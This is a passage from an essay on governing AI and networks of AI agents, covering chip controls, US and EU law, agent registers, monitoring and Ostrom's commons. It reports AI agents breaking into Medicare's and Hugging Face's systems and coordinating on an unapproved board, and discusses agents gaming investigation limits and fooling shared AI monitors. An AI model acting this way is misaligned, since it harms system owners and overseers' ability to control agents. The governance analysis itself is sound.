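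Chips are well suited to this kind of control because officials can count them, nobody can copy them, and a data centre full of them uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. The controls have made a difference. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips rather than a shortage of money. But the controls have not stopped smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The width of that range suggests that the authorities know little about how much smuggling takes place.

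More efficient training weakens the controls further. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to 1/64 of its original level in four years. A model that once took 10^25 calculations to train could then be matched using about 1.6 × 10^23, far below the level at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

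The same figures suggest roughly how long an export control can delay a country. If the country has only a quarter of the computing it needs for a certain model, it must wait 16 months for that requirement to halve twice. If it has a sixteenth, it must wait 32 months. This estimate ignores smuggling, home-grown chips and the possibility that the shortage leads the country to find better methods. A delay of that length can still be valuable if governments use the time.

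Open-weight models pose a different problem for chip controls, because anyone who downloads one doesn't need to train it. The controls can then limit only how many copies someone runs at once. That limit is useful if the danger comes from a million agents working together, but much less so if one copy is enough, for instance to help a criminal write malicious software.

Hardware is therefore the clearest exception to the leverage claim, though not a permanent one. It is a weaker answer to the authority claim, because a few officials in Washington decide who may buy the chips, and they can change their minds. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Because the government can trade these controls for money, they may not be in place when its own citizens want them.

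### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI models, so states have written their own. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, defined as those who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

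Neither state approves models before release. California's highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. The laws mainly require developers to disclose information, which can be valuable when they would otherwise stay silent. But reporting to California doesn't inform anyone else. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

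The federal government has preferred to rely on companies' promises. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies committed to internal controls, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Görgen notes that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitments.

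The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* had warned of this some years earlier, arguing that unless someone worked out how democracies could regulate AI in practice, companies would probably govern it through their own bodies, like Facebook's Oversight Board. The accord has some value, because a good auditor may find faults that a company would rather fix than leave alone, and a court may be able to hold a company to a public promise. But on the authority claim, the accord is evidence that a government with ample power chose not to use it. Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

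Existing laws still apply in the meantime. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the attack on Hugging Face. If the court accepts that a company can be liable when its agents break into systems, the case could achieve more than the accord.

### Whether the rules entrench the hubs

Most of these laws identify a hub and impose duties on it, which critics say strengthens the hub. Compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. A €5 million risk assessment would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion 0.025 per cent of that turnover, but it would cost one with a turnover of €50 million 10 per cent. The smaller company may sell itself to the larger one or never enter the market.

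The EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring their audience. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of these companies for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small companies, so concentration among the companies rose by 17 per cent.

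The data protection law applied to companies of every size, while the DMA and the strictest parts of the DSA apply only to the largest, so they are less likely to burden smaller competitors. A new marketplace with a million customers, for example, does not have to write the kind of risk assessment that AliExpress got wrong. Some of the DMA's duties also directly counter entrenchment by making gatekeepers open their services to competitors. The AI Act's threshold protects small companies less, because a start-up with few customers could use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and then have the same testing duties as Google.

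When the European Commission asks Apple and Google to keep nudification apps out of their stores, it relies on their power to decide which apps people can get. The Digital Markets Act is meant to reduce that power by letting people install apps from elsewhere. The more it succeeds, the less a request to two companies will achieve. Regulators will sometimes have to choose between opening up app distribution and relying on a few companies to block harmful apps.

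These laws can make the choice less stark by controlling how a hub uses its power. Under the DSA, a platform must give reasons when it removes something, and users can take the dispute to an independent body. The platform remains a hub, but these duties leave it less free to use public rules as cover for its own interests.

### Countries with no hub of their own

Governments outside the United States and China can also complain that they have little influence over foreign companies. Even the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following American export control orders, and The New Indian Express quotes an unnamed EU official as admitting that this could happen again. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, but in practice the evaluation may depend on another government. American pressure also makes enforcement riskier. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement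 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" after Google's fine was announced.

A country can have leverage over a company based elsewhere because it can control access to its own customers. Italy and Brazil have both used this leverage without a law about AI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it about a month later with clearer information for users, a form for opting out of having their data used in training, and an age check. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for defying its orders. X complied, paid its fines and was back by October.

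However, Italy and Brazil are large markets, and a company might leave a small one. Blocking a service also does not stop an agent that breaks in from abroad, as Australia discovered. Small countries have more influence when they act together. Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million people, could hardly have made Google redesign its search results alone, but it belongs to the European Union, which ordered Google to do so.

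## Proposals for governing networks of AI agents

The European Union could order Google to change its search results because Google runs the search engine. Suppose instead that tenants, landlords and insurers send AI agents to bargain over leases, and after some months most leases require newcomers to a city to pay six months' rent in advance. Nobody set that term, but each landlord keeps it because dropping it alone might attract all the applicants whom other landlords consider risky.

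An order to one company would not change this outcome. Researchers have proposed several ways to govern such networks, but hardly anyone has tried them on AI agents with different owners. The best evidence comes from older arrangements, including fisheries, stock exchanges and the web's security system.

### Designing the market in advance

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind want people to design the markets in which AI agents meet. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be planned or accidental, and it may be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect the present course to lead to an accidental and highly permeable one, in which a crash among agents could cost people money before anyone noticed.

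A separate currency for agents, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money, could make the boundary less permeable. It could also make bargaining fairer. In a scheme based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, every user gets the same budget, and agents bid for shared resources such as computing time. If two users have 100 credits each and want the same hour on a powerful computer, one might pay 30 for it while the other saves all 100 for later. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would prefer what the other ended up with, including the unspent credits. But equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and people without an agent would be left out of the bidding.

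A later paper from the same team, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears across a group of agents, none of which has it alone. It proposes four layers of protection: rules for the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the layers failed independently, one in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four relied on the same AI model to judge what is dangerous, a trick that fooled the model might defeat every layer at once, and as many as one in ten dangerous events could get through.

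The market's rules might include a small fee on each message to stop agents from flooding one another with offers. At a tenth of a cent per message, a tenant's agent that sent 20 messages would pay 2 cents, while a company whose agents sent two million would pay $2,000. Other rules would require a person to approve important results, such as a signed lease, although Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could keep up. A clerk who had to approve 400 leases in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each.

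Careful agents may also lose business to careless ones. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that leave a harbour and hear a warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back. The other ten return with a full catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that making each agent safe is not enough, because agents that ignore good rules may outpace those that follow them.

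*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests safety certificates, which would let careful agents charge more. But customers will pay extra only if they would lose something in an accident, and a landlord whose agent treats applicants badly may lose nothing. Bariach and Law describe agents as entering an environment with no fines, but this overstates the problem, since courts can fine the agents' owners. If someone can find the careless landlord, a fine large enough to cancel his profit would remove his advantage.

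*Distributional AGI Safety* also argues that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single very capable AI, because overseers can regulate visible dealings without having to understand what happens inside a model. This is plausible for dealings that pass through the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had never approved. Market design addresses the leverage claim by giving overseers a place to intervene in a network that lacks one, but agents that can trade elsewhere can avoid it. Many of the measures don't exist yet, as the paper admits.

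### Names and records for agents

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that no one can assign liability for an AI's actions without connecting them to the humans behind the AI. It calls this connection "thin" identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require the connection before an agent could enter the market. Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have a unique identifier in a central directory, linked to its owner's verified legal identity.

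Agents could also carry credentials, which *Virtual Agent Economies* compares to licences or certificates:

1. A landlords' association checks an agent's record and signs a digital statement about it with a secret key.
2. The landlord's agent stores the statement and shows it to a tenant's agent.
3. The tenant's agent uses the association's public key to confirm that the association signed the statement and that nobody has altered it. It must still decide whether to trust the association.

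To trace a harm to its source, investigators would also need a log of what the agents did. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later entry to hide the change. This makes later changes easier to detect, but it can't show whether an entry was true when it was written or whether two agents made a side deal they never recorded.

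Standards for how agents communicate are the most developed. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Standards for identifying agents are less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their identity, only in February 2026.

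The remaining proposals may be slow to carry out, judging by a similar effort in stock markets. In 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, the SEC told American exchanges and brokers to build a single record of every order in shares and options. They took about twelve years, although they were all already licensed and regulated.

Identifiers probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much either, because agents that break into a company's computers are unlikely to present valid credentials. Registration mainly helps trace agents whose owners follow the rules. A closed market can turn away unregistered agents more easily than a public website can.

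Identifying an agent's owner does little for someone the agent has harmed if the owner cannot pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would have a registered name and its own assets, so someone it harmed, such as a tenant, could sue it without working out which copy of which model had made the mistake. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create similar "Automated Companies". Owners could set up thousands of these companies with almost no assets and abandon any that cause harm. Compulsory insurance would reduce that risk.

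Treating a group as one legal person makes sense if its members pursue a common goal. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, helped develop this idea of "group agency" for companies and states. OpenAI's swarm might qualify because its agents divided up a shared task, but the agents in the rental market would not, because tenants' agents and landlords' agents have opposing goals.

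Identity and records therefore show who is responsible for particular acts, but not for the six months' rent in advance that the leases have in common. As Baronchelli argues, no one sets the prevailing terms, although each bargain has an author, so even a perfect record of every lease would not show whom to blame for that shared term.

### Who controls the register

A directory that every agent must join would be a new hub, and probably a chokepoint, because whoever ran it could shut a business out of the market by removing its agents from the listing. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or even the agents themselves, might capture such a system and use it as a weapon. They say that its governors must remain accountable, but they don't explain how to ensure this.

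*Virtual Agent Economies*, published three months earlier, had proposed identifiers that each owner controls without a central authority. One version would anchor them to the Bitcoin blockchain to make them resistant to censorship. Nobody could switch off such an identifier, just as nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, so it would protect a dissident's agent from a hostile government but also a fraudster's agent from a court. The court would have to order the organisations that had vouched for the fraudster to withdraw the credentials they had issued.

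The web has already tried a compromise, in which many organisations issue the certificates that browsers use to check whether a site is genuine. In 2011 someone broke into one of these organisations, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and forged a certificate for Google. Attackers then used it to spy on about 300,000 internet users, most of them in Iran. When the forgery came to light, browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Engineers later introduced public logs of new certificates so that site owners can discover forgeries.

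Encouragingly, a corrupt or careless registrar lost its power without bringing down the whole system. But a few browser makers, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, held the power to exclude it. Having many registrars had shifted control to the companies that decide which registrars to accept. A register of AI agents could easily end up the same way, with a few large AI companies deciding whose credentials their agents accept. A law could require these companies to give reasons for rejecting a registrar and to let the registrar appeal.

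Registers also threaten privacy, since a complete record of someone's agent would reveal a lot about that person. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. An agent could prove that a tenant earns enough to pay the rent while keeping her salary secret, so the landlord's agent could not raise the rent to match it.

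### Harm that lies in the pattern

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a harm can lie entirely in a pattern across millions of decisions. Together, the decisions can put one group at a disadvantage that no one intended, even if each has someone who answers for it and a working right of appeal. They consider this a failure of legitimacy as well as fairness. They hold that governments must not leave such patterns to algorithms, and that an institution must be able to see them and have the power to correct them.

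Individual complaints are not enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 2,000 letting agents each handle 50 applications from long-standing residents and 50 from newcomers, and that they tend to reject 20 per cent of the residents and 25 per cent of the newcomers. At any one agent, chance typically shifts the gap by about 8 percentage points, so neither the agent nor a rejected newcomer could distinguish a real 5-point gap from chance. Across all 2,000 agents, chance typically shifts it by only about 0.2 points, so the 5-point gap would be easy to detect.

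People can also win individual appeals without changing the method behind the decisions. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had honestly claimed benefits. Tribunal members ruled against the method in individual cases from 2017, but the government didn't appeal and kept using it until late 2019. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful. Robodebt had a single owner, so it would have been much easier to correct than the rental market.

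People outside government can also find such patterns if they pool their data. In 2025 researchers at Oxford and the organisation Worker Info Exchange analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. They found that Uber's typical share of a fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent after the company began setting pay with a new algorithm. Uber disputed the findings, and the drivers, who were volunteers, may not be typical. But no driver could have discovered the group-wide change from his own trips alone, and none could reverse it.

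A legislature has that power, even when nobody wrote the terms. Since May 2026, English law has generally stopped private landlords from asking for more than one month's rent in advance. A rule like this applies to every new lease, whoever or whatever negotiated it, so the legislature does not need to identify who wrote the terms. This is a strong reply to the leverage claim. However, the landlords' agents might respond by demanding a guarantor instead, so someone has to keep monitoring what they do after the law changes.

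Monitoring would have to be partly automatic. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that occasional manual checks cannot keep up with agents and that oversight must become continuous. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers, in which software flags suspicious deals, a second automated system freezes them, and human experts review the hardest cases. If the software flagged one in 1,000 of ten million daily deals and the second system settled 99 per cent of those, people would have to review 100 a day. But those 100 might not include any leases that require six months' rent in advance, because once the term is common, no single lease that contains it looks suspicious. The reviewers would also need statistics on all the leases.

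Engin and colleagues also object to letting one AI system answer for another, since this lengthens the chain of authority without leading to a person who can bear responsibility. They accept automated monitoring as long as people with real power act on what it finds. They think the institutions that could do so are still in early development.

Agents may learn to stay just below any limit that triggers an investigation. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends changing the limits and keeping them secret, as auditors do. Secrecy conflicts with Lazar's requirement that citizens be able to check whether those in power are acting within their rules. One solution would be to show each month's limits to a court and publish them a year later.

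### Several authorities or one sovereign

Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own AI agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. There would be no equivalent of the single sovereign to whom Thomas Hobbes thought people must submit to escape disorder. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement he sees in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach a person with the authority to put it right.

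The aftermath of the Flash Crash fits his description, since exchanges, regulators and prosecutors each did their part without needing the others' powers. But the case of an investor who lost money on a trade priced just short of the threshold for cancellation fails Baronchelli's test, even though the investor could write to many institutions.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* reports that Hobbes compared corporations that exercised independent judgment to worms in a man's entrails. His objection has some force here, since a registry, a platform and a tribunal could each send a tenant to one of the others, and the problem of many hands would reappear among the regulators. The standard definition of polycentric governance partly answers this objection. *Polycentricity* describes many centres of decision with limited powers of their own, under an overarching set of rules. Those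 rules can determine who decides when two authorities disagree. Baronchelli's few platforms would have no such rules between them, so they would not count as polycentric governance.

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, gathered much of the evidence that people can govern a shared resource without a sovereign or private owners. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who had fought over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they listed the places, drew lots for them each September and moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort, because anyone who took the wrong place would meet the person whose turn it was. Bariach and Law's harbour has no rule like this.

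Ostrom also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries where newcomers kept arriving and nobody could agree on limits. She compared them with arrangements that lasted and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tend to meet.

| Ostrom's condition | What it might require among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Registration, and a way to refuse unregistered agents |
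| Rules that suit local conditions | Different rules for leases, wages and electricity |
| Users can help to change the rules | Votes for the people whom the agents represent |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Inspectors whom tenants as well as landlords can replace |
| Penalties that start small and increase | A warning or a small fine before exclusion |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A tribunal that can freeze a deal at once and hear both sides within days |
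| Governments respect the users' right to organise | A law that recognises the market's own rules |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Local markets within national and international rules |

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for these conditions, mostly in fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. The conditions may not carry over to AI agents. Alanya had about 100 fishers who knew one another and expected to be there the next year, whereas an agent can make a thousand copies of itself in a minute. *The Ostroms on self-governance* (Lewis and Aligica, 2024) traces some of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom's thinking to cybernetics and its idea of control through feedback. Feedback worked well in Alanya because the people hurt by a violation saw it themselves and could respond the same morning.

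Landlords could govern themselves for their own benefit, as the fishers did, but at their tenants' expense. A price-fixing cartel meets several of Ostrom's conditions, since it has clear membership, watches its members and punishes those who cheat. Self-government by the owners of agents can therefore be unfair to people outside the group, and tenants would need votes of their own or a legislature that protects them.

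In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, moved to the free software behind Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers. No one could expel Gab because no one owned the network. But many server operators blocked the exchange of messages with Gab, and several app makers blocked it too, so it kept running but was largely cut off. This shows that authorities can act together against a conspicuous newcomer even when no one rules over them all. They would find it harder to act against a harmful term in their own contracts, especially if they profit from it.

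### A say for the people affected

*Modular Politics* (2020) points out that "monarchy and oligarchy" prevail on the dominant social platforms, although software for voting and deliberating online is as old as the social internet. People lack influence over these platforms mainly because the owners don't have to share power. The same could be true of agent markets, however good their voting software is.

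A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and invited about 450 of those who replied to discuss online fraud, including fake advertisements that used celebrities' faces. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses. Parliament passed a law imposing similar duties that summer, which is good evidence against the claim that democratic bodies are too slow. The law also tightened rules for banks and phone companies, so it is hard to say how much the assembly's ideas contributed to any later fall in fraud.

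An assembly's influence depends on whether anyone acts on its advice. In France 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change, and President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered. His government then weakened or dropped many, and the citizens gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. AI companies have even less obligation to act on such advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability, to the list it used for its commercial model.

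Workers can bargain for more because they can withhold their labour. Since 2021 Spanish companies have had to tell employees' representatives which factors and rules their algorithms use in decisions about working conditions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt wider rules for platform work, which require a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker or close an account. These rights help with responsibility and authority, but they apply between an employer and its workers. A self-employed courier whose agent bargains with fifty companies' agents may have no single employer to negotiate with. Her union would have to seek minimum terms for the whole trade. Competition law may treat self-employed workers who agree on prices as a cartel, although the European Commission has relaxed its approach for those in a weak position.

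People with no agent, or a poor one, could also use a public one. A tenants' union or a city could run an agent for tenants and use the records of thousands of negotiations to detect patterns that no single tenant would see. That would take computing power and a suitable model. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training methods and data sources, which was trained on a public supercomputer. It is less capable than the leading commercial models, so its users might get worse deals, as the employees with weaker agents did in Anthropic's market. Like most of its competitors, it also depends on Nvidia, which supplies the Swiss supercomputer's processors.
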